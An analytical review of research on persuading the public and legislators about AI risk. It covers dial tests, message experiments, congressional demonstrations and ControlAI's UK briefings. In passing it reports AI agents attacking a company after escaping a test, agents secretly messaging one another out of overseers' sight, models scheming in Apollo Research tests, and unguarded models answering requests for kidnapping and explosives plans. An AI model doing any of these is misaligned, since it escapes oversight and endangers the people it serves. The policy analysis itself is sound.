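Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of dial tests in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, both held after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. The script tested on 28 and 29 July did not rely on the attack. As more details emerged, a second script, tested on 13 and 20 August, described it. Both scripts began with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed rules.

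In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, perhaps because they distrusted the executives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, although OpenAI had disclosed it more than three weeks earlier, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

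Some of this effect may come from other changes to the script, or from a different set of people in the room, rather than from the incident. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and its summary does not give the number of participants or their ratings. The second version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have headed off sceptics' objections. Participants responded with references to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The second version also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users of AI did not think it applied to them. Its replacement, an argument that AI is dehumanising, scored much better.

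A survey experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly give each respondent either the executives' warnings or the incident and keep the rest of the script the same. They would need about 400 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share who find catastrophe plausible. Testing whether the incident helps more with conservatives than with liberals would take nearly 800 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in all, to detect a 10-point difference between the two effects. Focus groups are far too small for either comparison.

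The first round also produced a result that makes the dispute about plausibility less important. Participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The six were:

- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
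- more say for citizens over data centres

If this is right, an advocate who wants the public to back incident reporting does not have to prove that AI could cause a disaster. It also fits Sahn and colleagues' finding that a more alarming description of a problem made people angrier but did not increase their approval of a remedy. But the same result suggests that the Hugging Face story can do little to raise support for those policies. The story might still make people care more about them, for instance enough to call a legislator, but focus groups cannot measure that.

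After hearing about present and future dangers, conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals were more likely to doubt that the rules would work, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

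Engagious also tested an optimistic script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims. The result is weaker evidence than it might seem about how the safety message would fare against real opposition, because industry lobbyists would probably write a better script and aim it at a legislator's district.

### Members of the House at the keyboard

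A demonstration goes further than a story because the audience can see the system work. On 22 April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security hosted a closed-door session on AI models that lack the safeguards built into ordinary chatbots. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports.

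According to the Politico article in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), the session was open to all House members. The presenters showed them American and foreign models with their names hidden. NCITE (2026) adds that members and students typed in questions about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models gave detailed answers where a mainstream chatbot would refuse. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters that it answered "in under three seconds".

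Members came out alarmed. August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary", and Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the tools were easy to obtain, making it more likely that the wrong person would get one. Politico quoted four members, all Republicans. The committee called the event bipartisan, but the published accounts do not show how Democrats reacted.

Members' later actions are harder to connect to the session, but the committee did invite NCITE back on 1 September for an all-day exhibition, this time for the whole of Congress. According to NCITE (2026), Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska stopped at all seven laptop stations and had not known that such models existed. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that typing the question oneself was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson" compared with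 a briefing or a piece of paper.

These events did not test that claim about persuasion. Attendance was voluntary, so members with an interest in security were more likely to come. Garbarino's committee organised the session, and he almost certainly already thought the subject mattered. NCITE's evidence for its impact consists mostly of remarks that members and staff made within minutes of seeing the models. A better test would be to offer early places to a random half of the offices that asked for one, and to compare what the two halves said and co-sponsored before the second half attended.

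Garbarino's later statements show that seeing a danger does not settle what to do about it. In May the AI company Anthropic gave the committee a separate demonstration of its Mythos model. The model found a weakness in a bank and emptied accounts when told to, and it could also repair the weakness. Garbarino concluded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that Congress should act soon. He wanted testing and guardrails, but he also wanted government defenders to have access to the most advanced models and a federal law that would override state ones. He said, "I don't think we should slow down." An advocate of a pause could have shown him the same demonstration and expected him to conclude that we should.

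### What one case can prove

A real case answers the objection that the danger is imaginary. Before July 2026, a legislator could dismiss AI agents coordinating an attack on a company as a film plot, and an executive's prediction would give them little reason to change their mind unless they trusted the executive. After the attack, the argument no longer depended on a forecast. The incident also had a date, a victim and a company to hold responsible, which gave legislators something to ask about in a letter or mention in a bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that House members introduced a bill on emergency shutdown within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Ogles, who had attended the April demonstration, co-signed a letter to OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following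 Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)).

Proof that something can happen is weak evidence of how often it does. Suppose a senator thinks there is an 80% chance that attacks by AI agents are rare, occurring in 1% of tests, and a 20% chance that they are common, occurring in half of tests. If someone picks a single test at random and it ends in an attack, the senator should now believe that attacks are common with a probability of

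0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.93

But advocates do not pick tests at random. If companies run 1,000 tests and an advocate describes the worst one, the senator would almost certainly hear about an attack. Even if attacks occur in only 1% of tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The story should then leave the senator's estimate close to 20%. It has the same emotional force whether the test was picked at random or chosen as the worst, and a listener seldom knows which.

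AI models can behave very differently in tests than in everyday use. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A legislator who associates that attack with constituents using ChatGPT is therefore probably worrying about the wrong setting. Still, the public record may understate the number of incidents. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports that agents in different OpenAI test environments had been leaving messages for one another since May without humans noticing.

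One remedy is to place the incident on a scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigns three incidents from the summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, to Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control risk classification. A legislator who hears that rating with the story at least learns that specialists regard the event as more than a malfunction and can imagine something worse.

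The demonstrations raise a different problem, which is that a fluent answer may not be useful. Garbarino could see that a model produced a kidnapping plan within seconds, but not whether the plan would work, or whether it contained anything a criminal could not find through an ordinary search. To learn how much the models add to the danger, researchers would have to compare people who have access to them with people who have only the internet. That comparison is slow and dull to watch, so it doesn't suit a closed-door session.

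Vivid stories also change as people repeat them. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026), which retold an interview Garbarino gave to Punchbowl News, attributed the kidnapping plan to Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos. Garbarino had said he got such a plan in April, from one of the models without safeguards. The article also changed his three seconds to 30. Raw Story seems to have merged the two demonstrations, and a reader would conclude that a leading American company had shown Congress how to abduct its members. A legislator who repeated this version in a debate would be easy to rebut.

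Even an accurate account of a real incident does not persuade everyone. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* appeared within days of the disclosure and found few people willing to acknowledge the implications of the Hugging Face incident. People who accept those implications can still draw the wrong policy lesson. A story about agents escaping from a test makes an off switch seem like the solution, and Engagious's participants supported a "kill switch" among other measures. But OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after most of the agents had stopped, so a switch would have been useless without better monitoring to detect the attack sooner.

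## Extinction, jobs and children as the stated danger

Advocates of AI regulation disagree about which danger to name. Some warn of extinction, as in the statement that British parliamentarians signed after ControlAI's briefings. Others talk about lost jobs or teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. A long script can cover several dangers, as Engagious did by moving from present harms to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe, but a short email has room for only one.

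Researchers have compared messages about extinction, jobs and children on tens of thousands of members of the public. They mostly wanted to learn whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and which danger would make people act.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that attention is limited, and that discussing a speculative future diverts it from people whom AI already harms through biased decisions, misinformation or deepfake pornography. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes at length, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some critics add that the subject suits technology companies because it concerns what their products might do one day.

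According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it did not want these fears to distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation material.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this claim the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short lead text. Other groups read five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT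 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

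| Rating | Scale | Experiment 1 (3,000 in US) | Experiment 2 (1,500 in US, 1,500 in UK) | Experiment 3 (4,800 in US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
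| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one step and the rest had not changed their answers. Participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and thought present harms were more likely.

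Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, although they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were true of public opinion. The exception comes from the second experiment, in which the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, narrowly missing significance after the correction. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Chance would not usually produce so large a gap between the two results. The second experiment included British participants and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas participants in the third rated all of them, and either difference might matter. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is too small to support the critics' fears.

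The experiments do not refute the critics' claim about institutions. Respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with four hearing days must choose how to divide them between extinction and harms such as biased hiring software. Regulators' budgets and the half hour that a board sets aside for AI are limited in the same way. To test the claim in institutions, researchers would need to track whether committees that took up catastrophic risk then spent less time on other harms. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines minutes after people had read them, whereas the critics were complaining about years of coverage.

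Participants rated the impact of the catastrophes, if they happened, about as high as that of the present harms. These ratings are hard to take literally. Many people probably rated how much the subject bothered them in general, or could not imagine the catastrophe well enough to rate it. In either case, a legislator's agreement that extinction "would be serious" may be weak evidence of how much weight the legislator gives it.

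### Eighteen messages in competition

Campaigners also want to know which danger would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

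Jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls extinction the worst theme "across all demographics".

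The researchers used a technique called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, it would score +0.2. Making people choose between messages has advantages over asking them to rate each one separately, because many respondents give everything a high rating.

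But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the messages' scores must average zero. They show how the messages compare, not how well any of them works. Suppose the jobs messages would persuade 12% of readers to sign a petition and the extinction messages 10%. If readers could sense this difference, the extinction messages would come last, just as they would if they persuaded nobody. A message with the "lowest mobilising potential" could therefore still mobilise quite a lot of people, and it's also possible that none of the 18 messages has any effect.

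No one in the test signed a petition or contacted a representative. Respondents said which messages they found compelling, but people are poor at predicting what will make them act.

Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single one can change the ranking. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been around zero. Surveying more people would not solve this problem. The test measured precisely how Americans ranked these three sentences about extinction, but it is a much less precise guide to how they would rank extinction as a subject.

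Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, and the results weaken their case for the jobs message. Participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Such a person might pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then retrain rather than write to a senator.

The paper gives three reasons why extinction does badly as a stated danger. People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend their existing views when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves ever faster feels unrealistic. They also engage with and remember information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges having no direct evidence that they apply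 to AI.

Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* depicted it and still influenced opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers then knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages should become more effective as people see AI systems escape human control on a small scale. The Hugging Face attack came nine months after the test.

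The paper's other evidence about children is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent events such as the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and his family's lawsuit. They then rose sharply, along with searches for "AI suicide". Searches measure only attention, but people made these without being prompted by a researcher. Because the press covered the lawsuit as well as the death, the death alone may not explain the rise.

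### Opinions and signatures

The largest study that gave people a real action to take was about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The balanced statement combined the two.

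The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had people write arguments for their answer. Respondents could also say they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. At the end of the survey, a link took them to the chosen petition on Change.org.

In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the change that each statement produced, in percentage points.

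| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as an argument | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed opinion, but it had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The statement also did not significantly increase the share who chose the pessimistic petition.

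The study's design may have hidden part of the pessimistic statement's effect. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before going on, and many needed several attempts, while the control group had no statement to read. The extra work could have left readers less inclined to do anything more, which might explain why two of the statements lowered willingness to sign. It may be fairer to compare people who read different statements of similar length. In that comparison, people who read the pessimistic statement were about 4 points more willing to sign than those who read either of the others, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Battiston and colleagues interpret their results differently, concluding that politicising AI reduces mobilisation.

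Across the whole sample, 43% said they were willing to sign, but only about 320 people (3%) did so on Change.org. The polling company did not allow the researchers to put the link directly after the question, which may explain some of the gap. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

The researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment does not show whether any statement changed real behaviour. Even if they had, with groups of around 3,000 and a signing rate of 3%, only a large effect, such as a rise to about 4.5%, would have had a good chance of being detected.

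The changes in opinion did not last either. Among the 2,991 respondents surveyed again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their demand for intervention. With about 750 people in each group, the second survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full, but it could have missed an effect half that size. A US presidential election and the fall of the German government also took place between the two surveys.

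Older people may be an exception to the general pattern. Among respondents over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points. Battiston and colleagues examined more than a dozen subgroups, so chance alone could produce one or two results like this. But Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, which makes the finding more credible. Older people also vote in large numbers.

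### Public opinion in late 2026

The experiments ran before most of the public had heard of AI agents attacking a company. Since then, polls have shown widespread worry about losing control of AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September and published the results in October (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

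The poll also asked about government priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competition with China. Respondents could rate every priority as important, so the poll does not contradict a test that made people choose between dangers. But when the question mentions "human control" rather than "extinction", the fear that AI might escape control is no longer obviously less common than the fear for jobs.

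Other polls had similar results. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Worry about jobs was already common in August 2025, when 71% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

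These figures make the older experiments harder to apply. Hoes and Gilardi's participants in 2024 considered a catastrophe much less likely than present harms. Now that a majority believes AI could destroy humanity, headlines about that danger tell them less that is new, and a message about what to do may be more useful. Nobody has repeated the message tests since the summer of 2026.

People who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may still give it low priority. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. That may have changed in the United States, where data centres featured in major races during the 2026 midterm campaign. But the AP-NORC poll also found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so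 voters who care about the issue may not know which party to support.

### Which remedies people prefer for which danger

A message about a danger is useful to a legislator only if it supports a particular remedy. A conjoint experiment, the main part of the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, shows how preferences about remedies vary with the subject. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice.

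People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This difference was about four times as large as the one between proposals for government and private control, or between proposals for international and national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

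Each respondent judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare after reading about the benefits and risks of each. Their preference for safety was almost the same for all three, but their other preferences varied more. They favoured government over company control in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was modest for work and policing and stronger for warfare.

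An advocate who wants an international treaty on advanced AI may therefore do better to talk about weapons than jobs, even though jobs scored higher in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Americans might need more persuading than most, since US respondents showed no clear preference overall between national and international rules. The experiment did not test extinction or children as topics, and it measured stated support for proposals that nobody had to pay for.

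Respondents with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference than others for safety over innovation, and a stronger preference for government over company control. Many legislators and directors belong to this group, but they make up a small part of it, so this is weak evidence about their views.

### Why concern does not always become action

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise concern compared with no message at all. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with jobs, children and three other dangers, and found that extinction was the least mobilising theme. Both results can be true, because a message about extinction can have more effect than no message but less than messages about other dangers.

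The two studies also concern different steps on the outcome ladder, and a danger that moves people at one step may not move them at the next. People need only believe that AI could cause a catastrophe to rate their concern higher. To support a law, they also need to think it would help. To sign a petition or call an office, they need to think their own effort would make a difference and be worth more than anything else they could do with the time. This last step is difficult when the danger is extinction, because everyone shares the danger and can leave the work to someone else, and a signature seems a feeble response to the end of the world. A parent who wants an age limit on chatbots, by contrast, can picture both the rule and the child it would protect.

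This explanation is plausible but untested. Some evidence suggests that a fuller argument about advanced AI can increase support for policy. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI safety, participants spent three minutes reading about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate how much they have changed, especially when they can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

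Messages change what people do much less than what they say they will do. If people who said they would sign always did so at the rate in Battiston and colleagues' study, a message that raised stated willingness by 6 points would add only about four signatures per thousand readers. A direct test would randomly give people a message about extinction, jobs or children, or no message, and then count how many followed a link and contacted their representative. If 3% of the control group did so, the researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, or more than 21,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 4%. That is expensive for an academic study but well within the budget of a national campaign.

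Even if warnings about jobs or children proved more persuasive than warnings about extinction, advocates who mainly worry about extinction would have to decide whether the resulting laws would help. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that they could, because public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which would also be useful against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they concede that a campaign could stop at parental controls or a ban on chatbots for the young, which would satisfy the public without giving regulators any power over the most advanced systems.

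Battiston and colleagues' results give some support to the pessimistic version. Their pessimistic statement increased demand for politicians to act but did little to direct it towards particular policies. Support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose by similar amounts whichever statement people had read, including the optimistic one. Only a tax on firms that use robots was clearly more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. A legislator whose constituents are angry that AI is taking their jobs can therefore respond with a training scheme.

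## Expert warnings and private briefings of lawmakers

Most message tests show people a few sentences of text without attributing them to anyone well known. In politics, who delivers a warning can matter as much as its content. Advocates of AI regulation gained some unusually prominent messengers in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, signed it. So did Bill Gates and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

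### Moving the burden of proof

The advocacy group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, relies on this statement when it briefs British parliamentarians. García Martínez (2025) argues in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an adviser who says AI poses an extinction risk will probably hear "How so?" and must then prove it without a scientist's authority. If the adviser instead says that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies have given this warning, the parliamentarian can check the claim on the spot, and anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to explain why all these people are mistaken.

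Citing the signatories works by replacing the claim that AI could cause extinction with the claim that experts have warned it could. It is certain that they gave the warning but much less certain that they are right, and their names support the extinction claim only as far as they can judge it. They gave no probability, so a scientist who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign. The list also leaves out everyone who disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and a parliamentarian who sees only the signatories may not learn that leading scientists are divided.

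When a parliamentarian suspects the executives of exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez points to the scientists. This may be wise, since warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, none of whom is an independent scientist, did not convince American conservatives in Engagious' dial tests. But nobody has tested the statement on legislators with and without the executives' names.

### How a briefing runs

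ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in late 2024. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to many others without an introduction. Those who did not answer got further messages, and some later thanked the adviser for persisting. Those who accepted got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two staff members. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI and mainly used chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech.

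The adviser gives the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read. Some parliamentarians are surprised or uncomfortable to see the people building the technology on it. The adviser admits to having felt the same and asks what could be worrying these people.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from patterns in vast amounts of data, and its developers cannot work out its reasoning by inspecting the trained system. ControlAI summarizes this by saying that AI is "grown, not built". García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive its users or resist being shut down.

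Examples come next. ControlAI has used a 2024 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour. The study found that leading models were capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal their developers did not intend. García Martínez advises explaining how training works before raising such results, because listeners may otherwise assume that a scheming system must be conscious or evil.

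The advisers also show that other people share the concern. They bring newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll with ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. They quote Peter Kyle, who as technology secretary told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. They also compare AI with bridges and medicines, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them.

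Finally, the adviser asks the parliamentarian to sign a public statement and suggest a colleague who might be interested. One parliamentarian interrupted an early briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since brought up the next steps earlier in briefings.

One staff member objected that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that if a company developed a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!" A legislator who believes this has little reason to act, however alarming the danger. García Martínez replies by asking whether boards always work perfectly.

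García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of the pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, guided by what resonates. This is a sensible way to improve a pitch, but it cannot show which part persuades people, because every listener got the names, the explanation, the examples and the attention of two well-prepared visitors.

### From one in three to one in two

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff alone. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

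By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed the statement. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 of them in the Commons and the Lords. The later figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with other British campaigns. They put the sign-up rate at about 48.5% among politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign.

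The assessors mention more than 160 meetings. If the 48.5% applies to about 160 people, about 78 signed after a briefing and about 47 signed some other way. ControlAI also gives members of the public a tool for writing to their representatives, and its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. The assessors attribute only five to ten signatures to these emails. The rest of the 47 may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, in a debate or from the press.

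On the same figures, about 60% of the people ControlAI briefed after May 2025 signed the campaign statement, nearly double the earlier rate, although the statement had not changed. The pitch may have improved. Some people briefed early may also have taken months to sign, so that they counted as refusals in 2025 and successes in 2026. Or the later audience may have been easier to persuade because it included people whom earlier signatories had introduced.

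### The forecast about the word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement went on to receive more than a hundred signatures. García Martínez concludes that a campaign should want far more evidence before giving up a message it considers essential than before changing a minor detail.

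The wording of the statement helps explain the result. In its first sentence, signatories endorse an accurate report that laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The word "extinction" does not appear again. The views they state as their own are that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without departing from their party's position.

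The forecast's failure does not show that "extinction" was a good choice of word, because ControlAI never offered a comparable group of parliamentarians a version without it. That version might have attracted 60 signatures or 300. More than nine in ten of the roughly 1,700 members of the Commons, the Lords and the three devolved legislatures have not signed. The signatures are therefore consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' test, in which extinction came last of six themes.

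### The shutdown amendment

The campaign soon reached the House of Lords, where members raised the danger of superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. In the debate on 8 January, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". But in his formal question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, who had warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Government ministers probably find it harder to dismiss a warning from an intelligence chief than one from a campaign group or a technology executive.

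In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The full text, New Clause 12, appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Under the clause, a minister could gain powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or AI systems running in them, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The minister would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligent AI.

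The clause defines catastrophe as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. It does not mention human extinction, so a legislator who thought that idea absurd could have voted for the clause out of concern for hospitals and the electricity grid.

MPs debated the shutdown clause on 16 June alongside more than 40 other new clauses and amendments, but never voted on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, only three of the proposals went to a vote, and the House rejected each by at least 84 votes before passing the bill. With a dozen signatories, the shutdown clause would almost certainly have lost too.

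In September, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the Lords, again with ControlAI's support (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected it, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available, or companies developed it, elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). Adding more famous names to the warning would not have answered this objection, because it was about the remedy.

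Sobel had meanwhile introduced a separate bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and few bills of this kind become law without government support.

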